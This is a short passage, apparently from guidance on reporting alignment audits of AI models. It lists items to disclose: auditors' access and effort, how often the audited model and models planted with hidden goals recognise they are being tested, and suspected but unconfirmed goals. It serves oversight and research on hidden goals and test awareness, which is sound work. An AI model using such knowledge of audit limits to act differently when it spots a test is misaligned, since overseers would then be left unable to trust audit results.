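- **Access and effort.** These include the hours spent, the number of guesses allowed, how the auditors confirmed a guess, and whether they had the training data or an earlier version of the model. Any difference between the test and the real audit needs a mention.
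- **Awareness of tests.** The developer should compare how often the new model and the planted ones recognize a test, and estimate how this changes their behaviour.
- **Unconfirmed findings.** If auditors saw signs of a goal in X but couldn't confirm it, readers need to see that evidence, because "confirmed none" can describe both an audit with no suspicious results and one with many.
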